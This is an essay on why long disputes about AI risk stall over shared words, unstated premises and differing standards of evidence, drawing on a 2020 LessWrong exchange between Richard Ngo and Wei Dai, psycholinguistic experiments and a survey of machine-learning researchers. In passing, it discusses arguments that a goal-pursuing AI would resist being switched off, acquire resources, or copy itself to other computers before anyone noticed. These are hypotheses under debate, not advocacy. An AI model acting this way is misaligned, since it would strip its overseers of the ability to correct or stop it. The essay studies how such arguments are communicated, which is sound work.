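# Resolving long disagreements about AI risk: how shared words and unstated premises prolong them, and how to reach the point in fewer exchanges

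## A disagreement about AI risk that stalled

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do harm on a very large scale. People who study it disagree about how likely the harm is and what would prevent it. Much of the argument concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so nobody can run an experiment that would settle it. Both sides rely instead on concepts, analogies and guesses about how people will behave.

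Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, though people dispute what the word covers. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a future in which everybody survives can still qualify.

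Arguments about AI risk often run long without changing either person's mind. Sometimes the evidence is thin. Other times, the two people are using one word to mean two things, or one of them is relying on an implicit premise, a claim that an argument needs but that its author has not stated. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a simple example in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. Someone who rejects longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, will care much less about AI safety. Arguing with that person about the technology alone won't resolve the disagreement.

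When one side leaves a premise unstated, it tends to correct the critic's understanding instead of answering the objection, and the critic has to start again. An exchange is one objection and its reply, and the number of exchanges is a fair measure of how long a dispute takes.

Richard Ngo and Wei Dai had a dispute of this kind in May 2020, in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) is about what follows if AGI arrives as many AIs working together, as people do, rather than as one system. Ngo compared such a collective with a single AGI able to do the same amount of intellectual work. He asked whether people would find the collective's inner workings easier to understand, whether they could retrain it to have new goals, and whether it would be less "agentic", meaning less inclined to pursue goals of its own. He reached no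 firm preference. He first called such a system a "population AGI", then changed the term to "collective AGI" to match the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, though the older term survives in places.

Ngo himself wrote ten of the post's 23 comments, Dai wrote eight, and other people wrote five. Among the others, Donald Hobson doubted that the distinction between one AI and many is real, and compared it to deciding which icy bodies in space count as planets. He suggested ways to sharpen the distinction, such as asking whether both halves of the system would go on pursuing goals if somebody cut every cable between them. Nobody answered him, although a question about where to draw a line is probably the easiest kind to settle.

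### What "safer" meant

Dai opened by asking which success story Ngo had in mind, meaning a scenario in which humanity comes through the arrival of AGI in good shape. Ngo said he had none. He wanted to describe a way the world might be, and didn't think such work had to depend on any particular success story. Dai explained that he had asked because Ngo's post used the words "safer" and "less safe", and he could think of two meanings for "safer". It could mean more likely to get us to a success story eventually, or less likely to cause a catastrophe right away.

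Ngo used "safer" to mean that the main arguments for AGI being dangerous apply less well, which is not quite either meaning. Those arguments, he said, depend on AGI having certain properties, such as agency, unbounded goals, opacity to human inspection, and the desire and ability to improve itself, so they apply less well if designers reduce those properties. He raised two objections to his own view. Safety might not rise steadily as a property falls, or it might not rise at all until the property drops past some threshold. He set both aside because, he said, nobody yet understands notions like agency well enough to tell.

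Dai answered that his own view was very different. He thought most types of AGI were probably unsafe, agentic or not. At best, a few very specific designs would be both feasible and safe, and some of those might well be agentic. So it made no sense to him to call a system safer merely because it was less agentic.

This is partly a verbal dispute, a disagreement that exists at least partly because the two sides mean different things by a word. If it were wholly verbal, they could have agreed to say "less agentic" and moved on. But each meaning came with a different view of the problem. Ngo pictured several factors, where reducing any of them helps a bit. Dai's picture is closer to a combination lock, which stays shut if only three of the four digits are right. Ngo had already written down the objection Dai was about to make, about a threshold, and had dismissed it as premature. They quickly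 found a real difference in starting assumptions, in two rounds of questions, but were less successful in what they did with it.

### Who has to prove what

Dai had described the arguments for AI risk as "disjunctive", meaning that there are many separate routes to disaster and any one of them would be enough. His post listing them had thirty items by Ngo's count. Ngo suggested in reply that how seriously we should take an argument depends on how much people have explored it, found the assumptions it relies on and looked for ways it could be wrong. He thought this relationship was something like a logistic curve, which stays low for a long stretch, climbs steeply and then levels off. In his view, nearly all arguments about the future fail, because their authors have to invent new concepts to make them. He thought most of the items on Dai's list had not had even one blog post of critical scrutiny,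 and so belonged near the bottom of the curve.

Some arithmetic shows why this matters so much for a disjunctive case (the numbers are only an illustration; neither man gave any). Suppose thirty arguments are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. If each has only a half per cent chance, that falls to about 14 per cent. But suppose all thirty rest on one shared premise, which has a 20 per cent chance of being true. Then the chance that at least one is right can't exceed 20 per cent, however many more arguments with the same premise are added. Ngo made this last point without numbers when he said that if the arguments have premises in common, they aren't highly disjunctive.

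Ngo also suspected a halo effect, in which a couple of well-explored arguments make related ones seem more credible. He asked whether Dai's arguments would still be compelling if two better-known ones had failed: Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and Paul Christiano's about AI systems that come to seek influence. Dai said he thought he had done that exercise, and had written many of his arguments specifically for the case where Christiano's worry goes away. Ngo accepted this at once and withdrew the questions.

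Dai suggested that their remaining disagreement was about priors and the burden of proof. He had a high prior that making something smarter than humans is dangerous unless we know exactly what we are doing, including politically. Ngo, he thought, didn't share that prior and so expected Dai to prove the danger. Ngo said that seemed about right. He thought the burden falls on whoever proposes a mechanism by which the world might end. In his view, Dai was claiming a danger greater than any before it, even from AI that is "intent-aligned" (trying to do what its operator wants), and such a bold claim needs very thorough support.

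Dai did not find it bold. He argued that superhuman AI would be more powerful than anything before it, and that the damage civilisation risks doing to itself has tended to grow with its power: two world wars, then nuclear weapons, man-made pandemics and climate change. Solving one well-defined technical problem would not have removed any of those risks, so he asked why intent alignment should remove this one. He offered an analogy, which he admitted might be uncharitable. Someone before the nuclear age thinks the bomb is unlikely to threaten global devastation, since that would be unprecedented and nobody wants it. The only developed argument to the contrary is that some bombs might ignite the atmosphere, so this person proposes to avoid building those and otherwise not to worry. Dai asked what a fairer analogy to Ngo's position would be.

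He added that the end of the world was not his main concern. He worried more about futures in which humanity survives but its values become corrupted or shape only a small part of the universe. Those futures also count as existential catastrophes, under the second half of the definition, but Ngo had been asking him for evidence about the end of the world.

I don't think Dai's trend supports as much as he wanted it to. It supports a general expectation that powerful technology brings danger, but it provides little evidence about whether any particular item on a list of thirty is right, and much of Ngo's demand for scrutiny was about the items.

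They did discuss one piece of evidence, the COVID-19 pandemic, which was then a few months old. Dai asked whether it had made Ngo more pessimistic about how people respond once a problem becomes obvious. Ngo said it had made him slightly more hopeful, because quite a few countries were coping well, democracies had proved able to lock down, and the food shortages he had expected had not come. Dai replied that the response was still clearly poor and that people were dying needlessly. He said that, as a first approximation, a poor response shrinks every risk by some constant factor, so a risk worth working on before you allow for the response is still worth working on after. This argument depends on the factor being the same for every risk. If societies respond well to disasters they can see and badly to a slow corruption of values, then allowing for the response changes the ranking of risks,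 possibly in favour of the ones Dai cared about.

Ngo never replied to this or to the nuclear analogy. By then Dai had posted a second comment, about how they should proceed, and the conversation continued from that comment.

### The offer and the refusal

In his second comment, Dai said he had a good record of being sceptical of his own ideas, but was too lazy, or had too many interests, to write long papers that lay out every step and answer every possible counterargument. He offered instead to amend his existing posts until readers like Ngo could give the arguments a moderate probability, but he needed to hear the main objections people really held so that he could address them.

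This approach has more merit than the word "lazy" suggests. An author who tries to answer every objection in advance has to guess which ones readers have, and spends much of the effort on points nobody would have raised. Asking readers takes less work. An amended post also helps later readers who never see the thread. And if you share Dai's prior, you should assume the danger is real until someone shows otherwise, so it makes no sense to wait for a polished paper before taking it seriously.

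Ngo was still sceptical, though he said he didn't already have strong disagreements with Dai's arguments. He thought that if Dai had not yet explained them thoroughly, they were probably underspecified and used words and concepts that were wrong in ways that are hard to see. His example was "metaphilosophy", roughly the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical problems get solved, which Dai thinks AI systems may need to get right. Ngo said a concept like that seems to refer to something, but its connotations and underlying assumptions make it very tricky to understand.

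Ngo then predicted how the conversation would go. He would read one of Dai's arguments and raise an objection, X. Dai would reply that he had been claiming something else, that not-X was "one of the implicit premises" of his argument, or that the objection made no sense in the framework he was outlining. They would repeat this a dozen or more times, and by the end Dai would have fixed only the faults that Ngo could spot. Ngo compared this to making an AGI safe by patching it one fault at a time.

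The prediction fits their earlier exchanges fairly well. Ngo had demanded support for a claim about the world ending, and Dai had answered that this wasn't mainly what he was claiming. Ngo had asked whether the arguments would still hold if the better-known ones failed, and had learned that many of them assumed that failure from the start. The third kind of objection came from Dai, who had said near the beginning that calling an AGI safer because it was less agentic didn't make sense, given how he saw the problem, so the pattern applies to both of them.

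Raemon, a forum user, asked Ngo whether some other process would work better, or whether the whole thing wasn't worth the time. Ngo said he mostly wanted Dai to write something that looked compelling enough to deserve more attention, ideally a series of posts or a paper. He had glanced at a few of the thirty posts on Dai's list and found them short and not very concrete, and with so many it was hard to know where to begin. Another user, TurnTrout, asked what the alternative to patching was supposed to be. Ngo said it was to come up with powerful, predictive concepts and refine them over time. He granted that refining involves plenty of argument and counterargument, so the line between refining and patching isn't sharp, but he objected to assuming that a barely developed idea is basically sound and only needs fixing up.

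### The earlier argument with Shah

Ngo based his estimate of a dozen rounds on experience. He told Dai that he had recently gone through the same process with Rohin Shah, partly in public and partly in private, and that it had taken a huge amount of time and effort to get anywhere near agreement. AI Impacts had found Shah fairly optimistic about AI risk the year before. Ngo thought his own views were much closer to Shah's than to Dai's, so he expected the argument with Dai to be harder.

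The public part was most likely a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a critical review of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk. Two comments in that thread, both dated 16 May 2020, link to Ngo's earlier post *Multi-agent safety*. Six days later, he published the post that Dai questioned. The assignment of the two sides below is also only probable.

The disagreement was about a standard argument for AI catastrophe. The argument concerns a perfect optimiser, a system that finds the best possible way to score well on a precisely stated goal. For most goals, the best plan includes steps such as acquiring resources, usually called convergent instrumental subgoals, because resources help with nearly anything. A perfect optimiser trained in the real world would therefore almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, even if its goal looked perfectly clear to the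 people who wrote it. One side, apparently Shah's, asked what makes real systems safe if this is true of ideal ones, and did not accept "they will be less than perfect" as a sufficient reason. The other side, apparently Ngo's, agreed about perfect optimisers but thought they hardly mattered, because nobody is going to train anything remotely like one.

That disagreement is clear and takes only two sentences to state. But before they reached it, the two had to sort out what "large-scale" goals were and what it means for an AI system to "have" a specification. They also argued about standards of proof. One of them, apparently Shah, complained that a proposed standard would rule out nearly all work on preventing existential catastrophe, since one can always say that somebody else will probably solve such an important problem. Within the next week or so, Dai had a version of the same argument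 with Ngo.

This is a single case, and the account of how much effort it took comes from one of the two participants, who didn't count the exchanges. That participant was tired of the process when they forecast "a dozen or more." The forecast may well be good, but nobody got to test it with Dai.

### Three posts and no reply

Although Ngo had refused, he was willing to try the process on one argument if Dai chose one he particularly wanted discussed. Dai sent three short posts and asked for a quick response to each, after which he or Ngo would pick one to discuss in depth. He offered to continue by email, text, audio or video if Ngo preferred. He apologised in advance for delays, because his child was at home all day and his investments were taking up more of his time than usual.

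Ngo commented on all three. He raised four objections to the first post, which was about AGI and economies of scale. First, differences in intelligence between AGIs would probably matter more than savings on coordination. Second, people would be unwilling to hand all their resources to one AGI without knowing it was aligned. Third, if all the AGIs were aligned to the same person, that person would in effect be a dictator, and getting people to agree to a dictator is often hard. Fourth, once aligned AGIs had made everybody rich, economic competition might not be very strong, though military competition could be. He called the scenario possible but said it was far from a coherent picture in his mind.

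Ngo didn't understand the post on metaphilosophy well enough to object to it. Most or all of what Dai wrote about philosophy seemed to him to apply equally to thinking in general, and even to choosing a move in chess. He asked what it would mean to "solve" metaphilosophy, and whether one would then be able to answer any question or would reach a dead end. He said that, judging from the post, Dai could have some deep understanding that Ngo was failing to grasp, or could be using the word in a nonsensical way.

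The third post was about ways even well-behaved AI might damage human values. In it, Dai suggested that human values could fail in strange situations, much as machine-learning systems fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Ngo thought there were good reasons to doubt this, because people are much smarter than those systems and keep one another in check. Dai also suggested that AI might give people power so fast that their moral development could not keep up. Ngo asked how exactly his values would fail to keep up if he became absolute ruler of a virtual universe. He liked the second half of the post better because he could read "corrupt human values" as "manipulate people", a familiar problem, but he thought the argument needed a lot more work before it described a plausible existential risk.

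Ngo thought all three were too abstract for anyone to be confident that they applied. He gave an analogy that he called slightly stretched: someone born a thousand years ago, asked about the future, might have said that the most important thing was progress on "metatheology", or that the corruption of our honour was an existential risk. Ngo thought we could know that we aren't making the same kind of mistake only if we described our concepts more clearly than that person could have described theirs. He wanted an account of metaphilosophy so clear that anyone who tried to write an equally clear account of metatheology would discover that metatheology was no good as a concept. He allowed that this might be too high a target.

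That standard is very high. I doubt that "alignment" or "agency" would have met it in 2020. Ngo had called "agency" too vague to reason about in detail, even though his use of "safer" depended on it.

Ngo's own comments also suggest that his refusal was too broad. He was right about metaphilosophy, because he had no objection to make until somebody told him what the word meant, and trading replies would have been a slow way to find out. But his objections to the post on economies of scale were specific, so Dai's method of answering them one at a time looks fine for that post.

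Nobody found out, because Dai did not reply to the comments on his posts. Another user, dxu, took up one point from the third post, using the example of a person with unlimited power whose moral intuitions conflict on some subject and who has no time to work out which one they endorse. That person might do something terrible that they couldn't undo. Ngo answered that if his value system "no longer applied", as Dai had put it, then he couldn't do wrong by its standards. He also wasn't sure whether Dai meant that the wrong people would be in charge or that nobody would choose well, and that branch of the thread ends without an answer.

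In the other late branch, Dai asked why somebody had strongly downvoted two of his comments, taking one from 5 points to 0. Ben Pace, another user, couldn't see a reason either, though he felt the conversation would be hard to resolve and couldn't easily explain why. Ngo said he hadn't cast the vote. He guessed that someone had read him as asking for more rigour on important arguments and Dai as saying he was too lazy to supply it. He said that Dai put more effort into intellectual progress than almost anyone on the site, and that people held the site back by readily accepting ideas the size of a blog post without further scrutiny.

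### The work this leaves

Two people who want to have this argument again in fewer exchanges need a way to diagnose each round that goes wrong. "Safer", the thirty arguments and the pandemic caused different kinds of trouble, and a definition would have helped with only one of them. Before they start, they would also like an estimate of how long the argument will take, based on more than one person's recollection, so that someone with a child at home can decide whether to begin. They have to settle what the disputed words mean and write out their premises. Ngo wrote out his own premises within months, in a long report on AGI safety from first principles. One part, dated 28 September 2020, links to *AGIs as collectives*. Filan (2022) later interviewed him about the whole report in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*.

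Then they have to find a question whose answer would change somebody's mind. Ngo and Dai agreed on where the burden of proof came in, but this got them no further because neither had said what evidence would meet it. They also have to choose the form of the conversation. In a comment thread, a person can answer the second of two comments and ignore the first, which is how the nuclear analogy got dropped. At the end, somebody should write down what they agree on and what they still dispute, in words both people accept. Ngo and Dai left no such summary, so readers have to work out their positions from 23 comments.

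## Diagnosing why the two sides talk past each other

"We can always just turn it off" is a common objection to worrying about AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 35 per cent of surveyed AI experts agreed with a version of it. People who do worry tend to reply that it misses the point, and it can do so for several unrelated reasons.

The critic may be picturing a chatbot while the other person is picturing a system that makes long-term plans. The case for danger may rely on an unstated premise, such as that the system could copy itself to other computers before anyone noticed a problem. The critic may never have encountered the argument that a system with a goal will try to stay switched on. One person may want a documented case while the other accepts a thought experiment. Or the critic may mistake a claim about what AI could do for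 a demand for some policy, and argue against the policy.

These cases all feel much the same to the people arguing, because the reply is always some form of "that's not what I'm saying". But a definition only clears up the confusion about chatbots.

### Different meanings for one word

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of an ordinary concept people hold. They gave each of 1,799 people in the US, recruited online, one target, either an animal or a politician. Someone who got "finch" saw 36 pairs of other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar to a finch. Every pair appeared twice, so the researchers could tell a stable opinion from a random click. People repeated their own answer 88 per cent of the time, but two different people were, on average, as likely to disagree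 as to agree.

The researchers then sorted people into groups with similar patterns of answers. Their statistical model keeps the number of groups small, adding another only if it fits the answers better after allowing for people's inconsistency. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 distinct concepts for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate the number in the whole population, they used a method ecologists use to estimate the total number of species from a sample. They estimate that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. Two random people had about a 14 to 70 per cent chance of sharing the same variant for an animal, depending on the animal, and a 13 to 33 per cent chance for a politician. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart, produced similar counts.

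On every trial of the first experiment, people also guessed how many others out of 100 would agree with them. They guessed about two-thirds, almost regardless of the true figure. Even people whose answer practically nobody shared thought they were in the majority. Guesses rose only once real agreement passed about 80 per cent.

Differences like these don't always get in the way of conversation. A person who thinks penguins are like whales and a person who thinks they're like chickens can still discuss penguins perfectly well. The experiments also measured associations rather than definitions, and they didn't include any word like "agent" or "aligned". Written definitions might make people's understanding of technical terms more uniform. But people differed more over politicians than over animals, and "aligned" is probably more like the politicians in this respect.

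An argument about AI risk also uses several such words at once. Suppose two people have a one-in-three chance of sharing each concept, which is the top of the range for politicians. They would have a 1 in 81 chance of sharing all of four independent concepts. Most of the mismatches would do no harm, but neither person would expect them.

A participant can suspect that the two sides mean different things by the same words when a sensible person seems to say something obviously false. Field asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One complained that people think the warnings are only about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Another said that people wrongly attribute the risk to "rogue AI", when it comes from slow damage to society, such as fake news and rising inequality. These two respondents could give opposite answers to "is catastrophic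 risk overstated?" without disagreeing about any facts.

### Why neither side notices

*Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), by the University of Chicago psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, tested whether speakers can tell when they have been understood. In each of 40 pairs, one person read out 16 ambiguous sentences, trying to convey a specified meaning of each, and the other guessed which meaning was intended. One sentence was "Angela killed the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have had the gun. The speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous, but according to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, they thought listeners had understood 72 per cent of them, when the actual figure was 61 per cent.

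That gap is smaller than is usually reported. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, and Chicago Maroon both reported that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong 46 per cent of the time. This doesn't fit the other figures. Listeners misunderstood 39 per cent of the sentences. Suppose speakers thought they had been understood on 46 per cent of those, and on 88 per cent of the sentences that listeners did understand (Schonwlad put underestimation at 12 per cent). Then they thought they had been understood on 0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 of all sentences, or 72 per cent, which is the reported figure. So speakers probably missed nearly half of the misunderstandings, and were wrong about a quarter of the time when they thought they had been understood, which is still a lot for people who knew the sentences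 were ambiguous.

Listeners were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a speaker can't learn much from hearing "I see what you mean". Keysar and Henly also played the recordings to 37 other people who knew what the speaker was trying to convey. These overhearers estimated the success rate at 56 per cent, which was not an overestimate. Since knowing the intended meaning wasn't enough to make people overestimate, Keysar attributed the speakers' overestimates to the effort of speaking. In an argument, a bystander who knows both positions may be a better judge of whether a point got across than the person who made it.

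Later studies had listeners choose between four possible meanings and found much larger gaps. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* quotes one in which Chinese listeners, hearing their own language, were right 44 per cent of the time but thought they were right 85 per cent of the time. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, found that half-knowing a language makes the problem worse. They played 12 sentences in Spanish or in a Chinese dialect to Italians who spoke neither, showed them a translation, and asked what the speaker intended. For example, "What time is it?" might mean that the speaker was impatient to leave.

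The Italians got 26 per cent right with the Chinese dialect, about what guessing would give, but thought they had got 54 per cent. With Spanish they got 40 per cent right and thought they had got 80. They understood the Spanish speakers better but overestimated their understanding by more, 40 points against 28. Mandarin speakers overestimated by more with the Chinese dialect (53 points) than with Spanish (45). Native Spanish speakers who heard the Spanish recordings were off by 48 points, but that comparison is looser because the researchers recruited them separately.

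Machine-learning researchers and AI safety researchers share many words, such as "agent", "goal" and "reward". If the finding about languages also applies to jargon, which is a guess, a machine-learning researcher is more likely to misunderstand a safety researcher without noticing than someone from neither field is, because the outsider would ask what the words meant.

### Shorthand takes exchanges to build

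The listeners in these experiments couldn't ask questions. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) studied listeners who could. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat on either side of a screen, each student with the same 12 abstract figures made from tangram pieces. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other to arrange theirs to match. They did this six times, with a new order each time. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating, except with two arms stuck out in front, and by the fourth round called it just "the ice skater".

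Directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure in the first round, and 8 words and about one turn in the last. The director named the figure and the partner accepted it straight away for only 18 per cent of figures in the first round, but for 84 per cent in the last. In a later study, *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one pair went from 54 words and six turns to four words and two turns.

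The shortening seems to depend on getting replies. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs mention an earlier experiment in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listeners could talk back. So two people make a shorthand together, by trying out descriptions and correcting them. Somebody who missed the early rounds may not know which figure "the ice skater" refers to.

"Instrumental convergence" is one such shorthand. It refers to the convergent subgoals in the argument about perfect optimisers, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. People who have argued about AI for years can use the term and move on, but a newcomer hears it without that background.

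Some of the early exchanges in a dispute are therefore useful, even when they feel like a delay. But the tangram task is close to a best case, because the students had the same pictures, wanted the same result, and learned after every round whether their arrangements matched. People arguing about AI have no pictures to compare, so "the alignment problem" can become a familiar phrase over several months while they still have different problems in mind.

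### A missing premise and a missing background

An unstated premise usually comes out in the reply to an objection. The critic says we could turn the system off, and the other person says, "But I was assuming it had already copied itself." The critic couldn't have known about that condition, which takes only a sentence to state. Once the critic knows it, they can ask how the system managed to copy itself, which is a much better objection.

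Sometimes one sentence can't clear up a disagreement because one person has taken several steps of background reasoning that the other has not. The number of those steps is the inferential distance between them, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky described in his October 2007 post *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. For example, to get from "the AI has a goal" to "the AI will resist being turned off", a listener has to agree that the system plans ahead, that its plans take account of what people might do to it, that being off would stop it reaching the goal, and that its designers failed to make it accept correction. Each of those claims has an argument behind it, and somebody who has been through them all can easily forget that they were separate steps.

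Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary explanation for why people underestimate inferential distance. Our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, and shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to explain where it was, but not what an oasis was or why anyone would want to drink. So people expect to be about one step away from their listener. A summary in the forum's later "SEQ RERUN" of *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* adds that people explain only the last step of an argument, when they should start from premises the listener already holds.

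This explanation is plausible, though the oasis only illustrates it and isn't evidence. The practical advice doesn't depend on the explanation. Keysar and Henly's speakers overestimated how well they had conveyed a single ambiguous sentence, and there is no obvious reason people would do better with a chain of ten.

A long inferential distance is recognizable when each explanation needs another, and the conversation keeps moving back to more basic ideas. The critic often can't form an objection at all, as happened when Ngo tried to respond to Dai on metaphilosophy. A quick test is to ask the other person to state the missing piece in one sentence, using only words the critic already uses. If they can, the trouble was an implicit premise, but if they need three new terms, it's probably inferential distance.

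People can also abuse the idea by assuming that anyone who disagrees hasn't done the reading, an assumption that no reply from the critic could disprove. Safety researchers in Field's survey were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts than the other respondents, so a critic who says "that isn't how training works" may be the one with more background knowledge.

### Different ideas of what counts as an answer

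Two people can share definitions, premises and background and still talk past each other because they accept different kinds of evidence. Field borrows a distinction from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take an engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or minor ones that will probably get worse. People who take a philosophy approach start from the most advanced systems they can conceive of, and are willing to use thought experiments that current technology couldn't reproduce.

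Some of Field's respondents commented on a short text about AI risk that they had just read. One found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to extending a line on a graph, and pointed out that by the same logic Moore's law, the steady shrinking of computer components, would end in impossibly small transistors. Both understood the text but thought that this type of argument shouldn't persuade anyone, so restating it more clearly or adding a second thought experiment won't help. You can recognize this kind of disagreement when the objection would apply equally well to any argument of the same type, whatever its conclusion. Ngo and Dai's disagreement about the burden of proof is another example.

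Different norms of discussion cause a similar failure. *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms*, a post about debates on AI policy, uses two definitions from Chris Leong. Under decoupling norms, you may ask people to consider whether a claim is true apart from its implications. Under contextualizing norms, people expect you to address the implications, and think you are careless or evasive if you don't. The post gives the example of someone who says that, all else being equal, a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder. Moral philosophers take this as a comparison of two outcomes, but to other people it can sound like a partial endorsement of murder.

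The same thing happens when someone says that a catastrophe caused by AI would be worse than a war. The speaker may still think it's wrong to start wars, and may also fear that endorsing one would make others more likely. An audience with contextualising norms will hear support for war unless the speaker rules it out. You can recognise this problem when the reply skips the claim and discusses what someone might do with it.

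The comments under the post show how hard it can be to diagnose a disagreement. They discuss the angry reaction to an article in *Time* magazine in which Yudkowsky had written about running some risk of nuclear exchange to stop dangerous AI. One commenter thought norms had little to do with the reaction. In this commenter's view, most people can't hold two claims and the relation between them in mind at once, so they replace the sentence with a simpler and crazier one. Another answered that five minutes of thought about which sentences readers would misread would have prevented most of the trouble. A third thought many readers had understood the article well enough and simply disagreed about how far anyone should go to slow AI down.

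If the critics objected because of norms or misunderstanding, an explicit statement of what Yudkowsky was not proposing should have calmed most of them. But if they disagreed with him about how far to go, a clearer statement would have left them just as opposed, and possibly more so.

### What Field's survey can show

Field tried to measure the gap in background directly by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10 per cent (111 people) replied. Two-thirds of them were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning.

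Sixty-three per cent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which contradicts the results.) Fifty-eight per cent had little or no familiarity with "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Respondents who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

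*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as showing that disagreement about p(doom), the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, comes partly from different exposure to safety ideas. Field's survey can't show this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried read about AI safety. Field also acknowledges that people interested in the topic were probably more likely to reply.

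Some of the groups are also very small. If all 111 people answered the question about scalable oversight, about 26 were familiar with it, and about four of those 26 (15 per cent) thought we can always turn AI off. There were probably seven safety researchers, since every average Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths. Most of them came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. A few people who know the vocabulary and worry about AI could produce much of such a weak correlation.

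One part of the survey could have shown cause and effect, because Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. People rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their views barely moved, and the differences weren't statistically significant. But only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading can't give someone a background that takes others years to acquire. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether closing a long inferential distance would change minds.

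Respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, the claim that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Safety researchers averaged 3.71, academics 3.35 and people in industry 3.36. The gap is small, considering that 70 per cent of the academics barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". The groups differed more on whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, with safety researchers averaging 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

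Many people accept something like instrumental convergence without knowing the term, and still think the danger is exaggerated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from rejecting its premises. These averages are evidence against that, at least for this premise. Seven people is a small sample, but explaining instrumental convergence to the academics probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

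### When they understand each other and still disagree

Perhaps most of these disputes persist because each side has many independent reasons for its view, rather than because of a misunderstanding. *Why We Disagree*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical Bob, who has thought about existential risk for five minutes, reading a post that took Alice five hours. He objects to one of her points, and they argue for days, sorting out slightly different uses of terms and slightly different assumptions, until he admits that she's right. That is real progress, but his overall view hardly changes because he still has many other independent reasons not to worry, perhaps about as many as the thirty Dai had for worrying.

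Self-interest is another possible explanation. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run AI companies, have estimated p(doom) at about 10 to 25 per cent, and that as of early 2025 they were still pressing ahead with development. If self-interest worked by making people deny the danger, their estimates should be lower. Yet one commenter on the post about policy norms reports that many people dismiss such warnings from the industry as marketing. If high and low estimates both count as evidence of self-interest, the theory no longer makes any predictions.

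Group loyalty is harder to rule out. Field found that beliefs came in two clusters. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. People in the other cluster expected AI to develop drives of its own and wanted researchers to worry. The clusters could reflect loyalty to two camps, but the beliefs also fit together logically, because a system without goals has no reason to resist being switched off.

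A better test uses a belief with no logical connection to the rest. The belief that AI systems might have a welfare of their own is a reasonable candidate. Field reports that it hardly correlates with the others and has similar support across the groups, which would count against loyalty as an explanation. But on a five-point scale, the safety researchers averaged 4.29 and the academics 3.29, so the groups' support wasn't similar.

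Two people can test how much of their dispute comes from misunderstanding. Asking "do you follow?" isn't enough, because people often feel sure they understand when they don't. Each person should write down how the other would answer a case they haven't discussed. Each should also write down how likely they think the disputed conclusion is, before and after the discussion. If the predictions are wrong, they still misunderstand each other. If the predictions are right and the two estimates have moved closer together, misunderstanding was a large part of the dispute. If the predictions are right and the estimates haven't moved, the disagreement is real. Groups of forecasters with opposed views on AI risk have ended up in this position.

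Telling honest judgement from interest or loyalty takes a different check. You can ask someone to judge a premise before they can see which conclusion it supports, or present the same argument under the name of someone on their own side. An honest judgement should stay roughly the same. If their verdict changes as soon as they see the conclusion, they weren't judging the premise.

These experiments show that misunderstandings are common and that people are bad at noticing them, which is a reason to check for one early. They don't show what share of disputes about AI risk are misunderstandings. Many long disputes are probably part misunderstanding and part real disagreement, like Ngo and Dai's over "safer". It makes sense to start with the causes that are quickest to check, since asking what someone means by a word takes one question, while filling in missing background can take weeks of reading.

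| What the reply sounds like | Probable cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "That isn't what I mean by 'safe'", or something oddly false from a sensible person | Different meanings for one word | Each person gives one case the word covers and one it doesn't |
| "But I was assuming that…" | An implicit premise | Write the premise down in one sentence and ask whether the objection still stands |
| "To see that, you first need to understand…", several times in a row | A long inferential distance | Go back to the last claim both accept and explain forwards, or agree on something to read |
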